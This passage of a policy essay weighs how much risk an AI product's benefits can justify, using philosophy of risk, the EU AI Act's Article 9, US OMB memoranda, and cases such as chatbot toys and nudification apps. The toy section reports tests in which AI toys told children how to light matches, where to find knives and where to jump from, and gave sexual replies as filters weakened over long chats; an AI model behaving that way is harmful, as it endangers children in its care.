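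The pattern may be partly accurate, since companies and regulators tend to remove products that are both dangerous and useless. But if liking a product makes it seem safer, a charming chatbot has an advantage over a dull screening aid for reasons unrelated to safety. The chatbot's users would then be poor judges of whether its benefits justify its risks. It would be better to have one group estimate the risks and another estimate the benefits.

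### Surveys of AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI is humorous" or "AI carries out medical diagnoses". They rated each development's risk, its usefulness and how positive or negative it would be overall. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the average scores were +35% for risk, −5% for usefulness and −20% for overall value.

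Respondents rated humorous AI the safest, at −23% for risk, and roughly neutral in usefulness. They rated medical diagnosis the most useful, at +32%, and thought art made by AI was fairly safe but nearly useless. Across the 71 statements, higher perceived risk tended to go with lower perceived usefulness, with a correlation of −0.52.

This inverse pattern partly comes from the list itself. Some statements describe uses of AI, but others describe good or bad outcomes, such as criminals misusing AI or AI improving people's health. Respondents could call criminal misuse both risky and useless whether or not they liked AI in general.

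Brauner and colleagues found that perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall value ratings between statements, and that benefit counted about 1.4 times as much as risk. They found no sign that risk mattered less when the benefit was high. People seemed to subtract the risk from the benefit, much as a net-benefit test does. But the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, so a general feeling about each statement could have influenced all its ratings and inflated the 96% figure.

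Nobody asked these respondents how many deaths they would accept for a given benefit. Their answers suggest people expect a novelty chatbot to be safe, so they might be less forgiving if it killed ten people a year. Medical AI doesn't always get favourable ratings. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alessandro and colleagues in which people considered medical applications particularly risky.

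Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that research of this kind could ever identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk. Like Fischhoff, they thought that people choose whole activities rather than risks, and they added that nobody knew how much weight each consideration carried. Later surveys have made the weights clearer, but they can't show whether the weights are right, because a majority might accept a risk that falls on somebody else.

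### Adding up everyone's gains and losses

If the aim is to do the most good overall, acceptable risk should rise with benefit. Product B produces $50 million of benefit for each death it causes, and A produces $2 million. A society that tolerates a certain number of deaths from technology would gain far more benefit by allowing products like B than products like A.

In *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2005) supports this kind of calculation as one important consideration among others. Critics often appeal instead to wisdom or intuition, which, unlike a calculation, doesn't give everyone the same figures to debate. She replies that they don't explain whose intuition should prevail when people disagree, and that no society has enough resources to save every life.

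Counting deaths also works well over many decisions. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson gives the example of compulsory seat belts. If they cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance variations largely cancel out. These variations don't cancel out for a single rare event, and after the largest catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, there might be no later decisions to average over.

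Hansson mainly objects that adding up harms ignores who suffers them. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. A repairman could stop it but would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, exposing 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Sending the repairman would result in fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him.

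That refusal would lead to about nine more deaths on average, which is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more persuasive version, where the choice is between exposing one person to a 90% chance of dying and exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, and many people would accept the slightly higher number to avoid singling someone out.

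Shrader-Frechette replies that an analyst can give extra weight to unfairly distributed risks. Someone has to choose that weight, though, and the choice is open to dispute, like the grades in Alexy's formula.

### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, then asks when that right can be overridden. He argues that a greater benefit for someone is not enough, because that would allow one person to be sacrificed for another's gain. But requiring a greater benefit for the person exposed would be far too strict, because a pedestrian, who gains nothing from a stranger's car journey, could then stop all traffic.

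Reciprocity solves part of the problem. The pedestrian lets strangers drive near her, and they let her do the same. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, while people far away live beside one that makes something she uses.

Such a system might still exploit some of its members. Hansson imagines a society in which one class has safe jobs and another has dangerous jobs that leave its members only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He therefore adds fairness to his final rule, which allows a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

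The maker of a product must now justify exposing a particular person to risk, instead of showing only that the total benefit exceeds the total harm. The rule's weakness is that "social system" can be interpreted very broadly. A and its bystanders form one system, but A's maker could point to the whole consumer economy, from which almost everybody gains something. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs further specification.

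### Can many small pleasures outweigh a life?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a form of contractualism that rejects adding up small benefits in this way. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a million people can't combine their small complaints into a large one.

Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* discusses a case, based on one of Scanlon's, in which saving one man requires turning off the power, so that billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. Most people would turn it off. If many people's enjoyment could add up to outweigh a life, we should let the man die if there were enough viewers.

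The case is harder when nobody knows who will die. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers air travel and assumes for simplicity that the people who live under flight paths never fly. Each of these 10 million people has a 1 in a million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be hurt.

Some contractualists judge such a risk beforehand, or *ex ante*. Each person on the ground can then complain only of a tiny risk, which matters less than what passengers would lose if nobody could fly. Others judge it afterwards, or *ex post*, and argue that somebody will almost certainly be badly injured and that this person's complaint outweighs any passenger's interest in flying.

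Both approaches have awkward results. Judging afterwards would forbid air travel and much else. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that refusing to consider how many people are affected would rule out practically all action, because ordinary conduct always carries some risk of serious harm to others.

Judging a hazard by the risk each person faces beforehand can hide how many people it is likely to kill. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes a hazard that must be released either over Florida, where one man would lose his leg, or over California, where 40 million people would each face a small risk of death. Judged beforehand, the man in Florida has the strongest complaint, but if each Californian's risk were 1 in 10 million, sparing his leg would kill about four people on average.

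Endörfer's own objection to judging beforehand is that it leaves victims with too little compensation. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm to falling debris. If $1 million would compensate for losing an arm, $1 would compensate for a 1 in a million risk of losing it, so paying Jeb $1 in advance would settle his complaint. Endörfer finds it callous to owe Jeb nothing more once he has lost the arm. He thinks that judging afterwards explains why Jeb deserves full compensation, and that it forbids less than critics suppose. Compensation can do much less for A's victims, because the dead can't be compensated.

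### The theories applied to A and B

In the first case, the ten deaths a year fall on A's adult users or B's patients. In the second, they fall on 1 million bystanders who do not use the product.

| Theory | A: users at risk | A: bystanders at risk | B: patients at risk | B: bystanders at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate welfare | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Hansson's rule | Allow if users choose freely | Refuse | Allow | Allow if bystanders share fairly in other benefits |
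| Contractualism, judged beforehand | Allow if users choose freely | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Contractualism, judged afterwards | Allow if users choose freely | Refuse | Allow if numbers can decide between deaths | Allow if numbers can decide between deaths |

The condition in the last row matters because there are deaths on both sides. A strict ban on adding up complaints would give no reason to prefer saving 100 people to sparing ten. But *So severe and close restraint* reports that most contractualists allow harms to be added if they are serious enough to compare with each other, and argues that this exception creates problems for contractualists.

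Reciprocity cannot justify A's risk. If its bystanders had novelty chatbots of their own that endangered A's users in return, everyone would get $20 of amusement and bear a risk priced at $50, so everyone would be worse off. The argument is more promising for B. If the deaths it causes fall on younger people who will one day be old enough for screening, those people may gain more over their lives than they lose. This doesn't apply to people who will never have access to the screening.

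The theories give different answers when a trivial product becomes very popular. Suppose A has 100 million users who each get $20 of amusement, while the risk still falls on 1 million bystanders. The benefit is now $2 billion and the harm is still $50 million, so aggregate welfare strongly favours A. A would pass easily even if an analyst gave each bystander's death ten times the usual weight. A contractualist judging beforehand would still refuse, because each bystander loses $50 and each user gains only $20, however many users there are.

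If a safeguard cut the bystanders' risk to 1 in a million, each would lose only $5, and that contractualist would change her mind. But one bystander would still die in an average year for other people's amusement, so A would remain unacceptable if judged afterwards. Anyone who finds that verdict too strict has to explain how this case differs from letting the man die for the World Cup. The only obvious difference is that nobody yet knows who the victim will be.

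### Who is entitled to rank people's pleasures?

Many liberals would object to a government judging how much an application is worth, because they think it should be neutral between ways of life. On their view, an official shouldn't decide that talking to a chatbot is worth less than going to the opera. People who call a pastime frivolous often just don't enjoy it. Such judgements also have a discouraging history, since authorities have at various times looked down on novels, dancing and cinema.

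A net-benefit test avoids some of this because it uses each user's own valuation, so $20 worth of chatbot use counts the same as $20 worth of opera. Shrader-Frechette records the complaints that this method relies on market prices, which do not distinguish good wants from bad ones, and that rich people can pay more for what they want. A liberal should worry more about the second complaint, because it means the test ranks pleasures by the income of the people who enjoy them.

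The objection is strongest when the only people at risk are adults who understand the danger. Few governments stop people from climbing mountains, for example, although most people don't enjoy it. If A's users knew the odds and still chose it, an economist would conclude that its value to them outweighed the risk, and that the estimate of $20 was therefore too low.

But a person's choice is good evidence of how much something benefits them only if it is reasonably free. Cole and Withey point out that what people would pay for cars or electricity is hard to interpret in a society organised around them, because there is an element of coercion. Similarly, if a lonely person has come to depend on a companion chatbot, her willingness to keep paying might reflect how hard it would be to stop more than how much good it does her.

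Neutrality is a much weaker defense of a product that endangers other people. As Hansson says, it makes a moral difference whether someone risks his own life or somebody else's for his own gain. A government that refuses to compare a user's amusement with a bystander's safety still favors one of them, because it must either permit the product and leave the bystander at risk or ban it and deprive the user of the amusement.

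Children are in a similar position because someone else always chooses for them. Pleasure can still justify some risk to a child, and parents do nothing wrong by letting their children swim or climb trees. But a parent who buys a talking toy is judging for the child whether the fun is worth the danger, usually with less information than the manufacturer has. Since the child can't make that judgement, the question is whether the parent, the company or the state should make it.

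Road traffic is still a good example for a defender of neutrality. Driving kills bystanders, yet the law treats driving to work and driving for pleasure the same, with one speed limit for both. Hansson's reciprocity helps explain why people accept this, since most of them make both kinds of journey. The law does let ambulances exceed the speed limit in an emergency. It can therefore give special treatment to saving lives without ranking anyone's pleasures, and treating B differently from A requires only that distinction.

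## How do AI laws weigh benefit against risk?

AI laws seldom favour a life-saving product over a frivolous one. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by the harm they might do. Companies that sell the riskiest systems it permits must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not specify whether a system's benefits make more risk acceptable. The US government set a clearer rule for its own agencies in 2024, telling them not to use certain AI systems unless the benefits outweighed the risks. In 2025 it dropped that rule but still required agencies to describe the benefits.

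### Four tiers of possible harm

Lawyers usually describe the AI Act's rules as four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High risk | Sorting job applications, credit scoring, many medical devices | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
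| Minimal risk | Video games, spam filters | None beyond existing law |

A spam filter saves people time and protects some of them from fraud, while a game only amuses them. Both are in the lowest tier because neither is likely to hurt anyone.

Product A, the novelty chatbot from the first section, would normally be in the limited tier, so its maker would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Product B, the screening aid, would be high-risk as a medical device. Each kills ten people a year, and B also saves 100 people, but B's maker would have far more duties.

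This makes sense if most novelty chatbots are harmless and medical mistakes are often serious. But the tiers depend on the type of use, not on a product's record, so A would not become high-risk just because it had killed people. Authorities would have to use other powers, such as the ban on harmful manipulation or general product safety law.

Benefit has a small role in deciding what counts as high-risk. When the European Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how large and how likely the system's benefits are, along with many other factors. It can take a use off the list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the change does not lower the overall level of protection, so a great benefit alone would not justify removing it.

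### What must the maker of a high-risk system do?

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that developed it, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated text of July 2026). The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, and keep revising the analysis after the system goes on sale.

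The fifth paragraph requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce those risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that will use the system. The residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must then be "judged to be acceptable".

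Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, lists no factors for judging it, and does not mention benefits. It also does not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider will often decide, because companies can certify many high-risk systems themselves.

The question about residual risk is still an advance on ALARP. Article 9 requires the maker of a high-risk system to ask something like whether the product is worth its remaining deaths, and ALARP does not. But B's maker would find that hard to answer if the 100 lives saved did not count, because few people would call ten deaths a year acceptable in themselves. So either B is unlawful or its maker has to consider benefits that the article leaves out.

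Two other paragraphs may bring in a system's purpose indirectly. Providers must test against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance to suit the intended purpose, so the permitted error rate can differ between a screening aid and software that marks exams. Purpose is not the same as worth, but it is hard to set a threshold without considering worth. If B is made more sensitive, for example, it will find more tumours but also raise more false alarms, and its designers can only choose a setting by comparing the two. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, so who is exposed can matter even where worth does not, as in British safety law.

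### How benefits dropped out of the text

The Act's drafters considered a rule that mentioned benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared the drafts in 2023, before the EU's institutions agreed on a final version.

| Version | How far to reduce risk by design | Test for residual risk | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "As far as possible" | "Judged acceptable" | Not mentioned |
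| Parliament, 2023 | "As far as technically feasible" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Providers weigh safety measures against them |
| Final Act, 2024 | "As far as technically feasible" | "Judged to be acceptable" | Not mentioned |

The Commission took much of its wording from the EU's medical device rules but left out the ratio of benefit to risk, which those rules use to limit how far risk must be reduced. Fraser and Bello y Villarino could not find out why.

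Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the Commission's version was unworkable, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. In practice, companies would stop at the "state of the art", which the Commission had defined so vaguely that it might mean whatever the industry's leaders were already doing. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also pointed out that in early 2023 Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, in order to keep up with OpenAI. They accepted that Google might have been too cautious before, but argued that keeping up with a competitor is a poor reason to change how well the public is protected.

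Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred Parliament's version because courts already have a body of law on what is reasonable. In negligence cases, judges in common law countries consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much less useful it would make the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but make driving almost pointless. They added that the most valuable AI systems may also be the riskiest, because both the benefit and the harm come from using them where the stakes are high, as in medical triage.

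A reasonableness test can also count against a product. Even if a company has reduced a system's risk as far as anyone could, the system may still be too dangerous for the little good it does.

One objection is that a company's engineers would be making value judgements that even judges find difficult, and that their employer would profit from a lenient answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accepted this, and wanted regulators and the people affected to take part in these judgements, with doubts resolved in favour of safety. Parliament's draft would have involved experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant".

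The final Article 9 omits both that provision and the comparison with benefits. The legislators kept Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" and adopted a limit on which risks the article covers from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. So a company must still make the difficult judgement, with fewer criteria than Parliament proposed and no duty under the article to consult anyone outside the company.

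### Medical devices have a clearer rule

EU medical device law weighs a device's risks against its benefits to patients, so B's maker could point directly to the 100 lives saved. The maker also doesn't have to make a device safer by making it useless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take an example from guidance on the international standard for device risk management. The manufacturer of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, doesn't have to reduce the risk of burns by turning the power down so far that the unit no longer works.

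Article 9 has no such exception, and turning down the power is plainly feasible. A provider could reply that high-risk systems must also "perform consistently for their intended purpose", which a unit that cannot cut fails to do. This argument would rule out safeguards that stop a system from working, but probably not those that only make it somewhat less useful.

B would have to comply with both laws. Article 9 lets a company combine its AI risk management with procedures that other EU laws require, so the maker would probably use the same analysis of benefit and risk for both. No similar law covers software that ranks job applicants. Benefits therefore have a definite legal role for some high-risk systems and an uncertain one for others, depending on which older law happens to cover the product.

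### Does Article 9 amount to ALARP?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a compromise between the Commission's wording and Parliament's. Teichmann (2026) argues in *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that the final Act in effect adopted it. On this reading, banned uses fall in the intolerable band, high-risk systems in the middle band and minimal-risk systems in the broadly acceptable band. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet the gross disproportion test.

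HSE's bands do not match the Act's tiers very well, because the bands depend on the size of the risk and the tiers on the type of use. A falls in HSE's middle band, but under the Act it would be in the limited tier, alongside chatbots that have never harmed anyone. The Act also imposes no precautions on minimal-risk systems, whereas a legal duty to take precautions still applies in HSE's lowest band.

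The safeguard from the first section costs $100 million a year and prevents one death. At $5 million per death, the cost is 20 times the gain. That exceeds even the factor of 10 that HSE gave for high risks to the public, so ALARP would let the maker leave the safeguard out. But a literal reading of "as far as technically feasible" would require it, because a safeguard can be technically feasible even if it is ruinously expensive.

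Teichmann can also cite the wording in Article 9 that measures must be "appropriate" and achieve "an appropriate balance". But that balance is between the Act's various requirements. For instance, removing bias from a system may make it less accurate, and the provider has to find the best combination. The phrase does not obviously refer to a balance between safety and money.

Article 9's third paragraph gives the ALARP reading more support. It limits the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A company could argue that the article does not cover a risk it can reduce only by spending $100 million to save one life. That would be odd if it meant nobody had to judge whether the risk was acceptable, so a court might prefer to read "reasonably" as a general limit on what companies must spend.

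The drafting history can support either side. The legislators dropped "as far as possible", which the Commission had once interpreted as ruling out economic considerations, but they also declined to say that residual risk must be "reasonably" acceptable. The text therefore probably allows a company to consider cost, but it does not set the limit at gross disproportion. A company that relied on that limit would be taking a legal risk until the courts decide.

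Even if Teichmann is right, ALARP would count only the value a system loses when a safeguard is added. The word "acceptable" is broad enough to cover the value of the whole product, and the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation lends this reading a little support. On this reading, the Act could allow a screening aid more risk than AI in a pleasure boat, although both can be high-risk. The main difficulty with this reading is that Parliament proposed explicit wording on weighing benefits, and the final text omits it.

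### Is the Act really based on risk?

The German law professor Martin Ebers argues that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. One of his main reasons is that it does not weigh benefits. People take risks to gain something, he reasons, so a law based only on harm leaves out what society loses by not using a system. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, announced his study with a warning about overregulation. Its members would gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

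Ebers gives the example of medical AI. Some neural networks are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow, but nobody can fully explain how they work. Medical device law would allow such a network if the benefit to patients outweighed the risk. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act would, because it requires transparency without setting out how to weigh it against accuracy. If the network would save more lives, a strict reading of the Act could lead to avoidable deaths.

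Ebers also doubts the evidence behind the tiers. He found that the Commission relied heavily on public consultations, and that the Commission conceded that representative evidence of AI's harms was scarce. During the negotiations, the Council and Parliament added uses to the list of high-risk uses with little explanation. The list can cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, because they are used in a listed field. The provider can claim an exemption but has to document the reasons. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This is a crude capability threshold, and Ebers objects that the amount of computation is a poor guide to risk.

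A defender of the AI Act could answer that legislators may weigh benefits once, when they write the list, so that companies and inspectors don't have to do so again for every product. The NRC took this approach with smoke detectors, but it set its limits by comparing the purposes of different classes of product. Under the Act, a spam filter and a game have the same rules because both are fairly harmless, and nobody had to compare their worth.

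This complaint is in some tension with another of Ebers's arguments. He thinks a risk-based law is a poor way to protect fundamental rights, because an act either violates a right or does not, and officials should not trade violations against gains elsewhere. If he is right, filling vacancies faster would not excuse a hiring tool that discriminates against women. Yet courts do weigh some interferences with rights, such as a loss of privacy, against the importance of the aim. A law could sensibly weigh benefits against risks to health, and to some extent against losses of privacy, without letting them excuse discrimination.

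Ebers believes the Commission can correct much of this without new legislation, by issuing guidelines and amending the high-risk list. He wants the Commission to weigh benefit against risk as a separate criterion, instead of treating it as one item on a list of risk factors.

### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

Companies now have more time to work out what "acceptable" means. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, which would probably include B. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* covers the deferral and the new prohibitions, including one on "nudification" apps. The amendment did not make benefits a factor in Article 9's test of acceptable risk.

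Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on risk management. If the Commission approves it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers.

The standard is unlikely to settle how much risk a given benefit can justify. The Commission asked for general methods and did not refer to particular uses, so B's maker may learn from the standard how to record its reasoning but not whether ten deaths are too many. It may be better for the standard to leave that question open. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe that people from the technology industry dominate standards bodies, which have little experience of human rights and make little room for civil society.

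### What happened to the American rule?

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, required agencies to weigh benefit against risk for AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Under its memorandum M-24-10, issued in 2024 during Biden's presidency, agencies had to document the expected benefit, with numbers if possible, and compare it with the risks. They were not to use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. Someone outside the development team then had to check that the benefits outweighed the risks.

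In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced these instructions with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum kept many of the same steps for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
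| Expected benefit | Agency documents it with metrics, or qualitatively if it cannot measure it | Agency documents it with metrics or qualitative analysis |
| Comparison | Qualitative analysis must show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives | Agency compares the benefit with existing processes |
| Benefits must outweigh risks | Yes | No such rule |
| Independent reviewer | Checks that benefits outweigh risks | Identifies concerns or gaps |

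The new administration kept most of the procedure, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses, but it dropped the rule that benefits must outweigh risks. An agency must still state a benefit, and an official must sign to accept the risk, but the memorandum does not require the official to refuse if the benefit is too small.

It does require agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". Unlike the old rule, this limits risk regardless of the system's value. A nearly useless system could meet the requirement if the agency controlled its dangers well, even though a very valuable system could fail because of one danger nobody could remove. A lot depends on what officials consider "proper".

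The 2025 memorandum may be more demanding in one respect, because it requires agencies to compare an AI system with existing processes even when they have good figures for the system alone. The 2024 text spelled out the comparison with alternatives only for benefits that an agency could not quantify. Suppose a veterans' hospital is considering B, which would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause ten. B's benefits clearly outweigh its risks. But if the doctors' present methods already prevent 95 deaths a year and cause two, they save a net 93 people while B would save 90, so the hospital would do better to keep them. The 2025 memorandum also requires agencies to consider the effects of not using AI, which would matter if the hospital had too few doctors to screen everyone.

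Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An important task can therefore justify weaker precautions, but the officer must give written reasons and report the waiver to OMB.

Requiring an official to sign off on the risk may be a weaker check than it seems. Vought encourages agencies to give the decision to officials who are accountable for the outcome of the AI's mission. Such an official will understand the project's benefits well but also has a reason to want it to go ahead, while the people at risk may be patients or applicants for government benefits. Hansson's method treats this combination of roles as a warning sign. The independent reviewer's comments must reach the official before the decision, but the reviewer cannot block the project.

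The memorandum also gives the public no legal rights, so a patient could not use it to sue an agency for exaggerating the benefit. It excludes national security systems and covers only the government's own use of AI, so it does not require a company selling A to the public to show any benefit.

Outsiders have few ways to check the benefits agencies claim. Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and a summary of each waiver, but the memorandum does not require them to publish their impact assessments. An agency might state in its inventory that a system saves time, for example, without including the measurements or the comparison that would show whether it does.

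## How are novelty products and high-value AI systems treated in practice?

General rules such as the AI Act leave a lot undecided, and what happens to a product often depends on what goes wrong with it. In 2026 two American states passed laws to suspend sales of chatbot toys, and the EU banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The companion chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The authorities cited harm and hardly ever said that a product was not worth having, though low worth may have made some decisions easier.

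| | Chatbot toys | Nudification apps | Companion chatbots | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Children, and parents who want them amused or taught | People who want the images | People who want company | Passengers and other road users |
| Who is exposed | The same children and their families | The people in the images | Users, especially teenagers and people in distress | Passengers, other road users, road workers |
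| Documented harm | Dangerous and sexual replies in tests | Sexual images made without consent | Deaths that families blame on a chatbot; signs of dependence | Cars entering a closed stretch of freeway, with no reported injuries |
| Response | Temporary sales bans in two states; Amazon removed most of them | EU ban | Limits for minors; a duty to look for suicidal users | Freeway ban in California |
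| Stated reason | Harm | Harm | Harm | A particular failure |

### Chatbot toys

In 2025 the consumer group PIRG tested four toys with built-in chatbots, sold for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations longer than ten minutes (Combs, 2025). OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

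FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and changed its Kumma bear after a safety audit. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two toys that did much worse. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. Alilo's plastic bunny, made for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for a second year, even though the company had announced a "rigorous" review after PIRG's earlier tests. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

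Other testers had similar results. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, tested three toys and called the overall risk "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children. In another test, someone told a robot called Miko that they liked jumping off their bunk bed and asked where else they could jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe.

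These tests show what a toy can say when an adult is looking for faults, but not how often children hear such things, and none included a count of injured children. PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, expects that nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first children raised with AI companions have grown up.

California and New York have temporarily banned AI chatbot toys. California's governor signed its ban on 10 September 2026, after the state senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the assembly 74 to 1. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), and expires four years later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on 24 November. It takes effect after the holiday shopping season, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot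 toys in New York* (2026). Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a bill to regulate the toys in Maryland failed and that members of Congress have introduced a federal one.

The sponsors of both laws talked mainly about danger. In his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's law, said that it "hits the pause button" so that the state can get protections right. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) quotes Hochul complaining of toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas". Both laws expire unless legislators renew them, whereas Britain's ban on radioactive toys reflects a settled view that such toys are never justified.

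One of New York's arguments comes close to a judgement of worth. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) notes that manufacturers promote the toys as educational, but objects that the toys will take time away from blocks, dolls and puzzles, which build skills that a chatbot toy cannot. Cross told Newsweek more bluntly that putting AI into things may sometimes make sense, but for children it doesn't.

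California's law, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), targets toys with a "companion chatbot", meaning one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. A toy that answers questions about dinosaurs and remembers nothing might therefore remain legal, as would a smart speaker that does not form a relationship with its user. The law counts anything designed, made or marketed for play by children under 16 as a toy. This matters because many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age range of 16 to 18.

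Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed the bill in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). He argues that researchers know very little about AI toys and will know just as little in 2031 if nobody can sell them. He cites Kumma as proof that public scrutiny works. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) adds that a ban would deny children technology that might benefit them.

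Kumma shows that a manufacturer can make a chatbot toy much safer, so under ALARP its rivals would struggle to argue that better filters were impracticable. But Alilo faced the same scrutiny and did not fix its bunny. A rule requiring toys to pass independent tests before sale would have kept Kumma, excluded the bunny and produced some of the evidence that Hinduja wants. The about 155 groups and experts who wrote to Amazon and eBay in November asked for roughly this, with sales suspended until such tests show the toys are safe.

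Before either state's ban began, Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys must get advance approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The children's advocacy group Fairplay found that Amazon had missed a few, and eBay had not taken similar action by 2 December (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents*). Amazon kept selling AI companions marketed to adults.

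### Nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material and nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

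For images of adults, the ban applies only when the person shown has not consented, and consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Someone who wants a sexual image of herself may still have one made. The legislators therefore acted because the people shown had not consented, not because they judged such images worthless or thought it shameful to want them.

A net-benefit test could give the wrong answer here. Suppose an app gives 1 million users $20 of amusement each per year and harms 1,000 people, each of whom would need $10,000 in compensation. The benefit is $20 million and the harm is $10 million, so the app passes, and more easily as it becomes more popular. The EU's ban gives the $20 million no weight. This seems right, because the users are paying for the violation itself. Hansson's rule gives the same result, since the victims gain nothing from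 any system that lets strangers do this to them.

It also explains why the EU did not just ask for better safeguards, which is the ALARP approach. The maker of a talking toy can filter out dangerous replies and still sell the toy, but an app built to undress people in images without their consent would have no use if that function were blocked.

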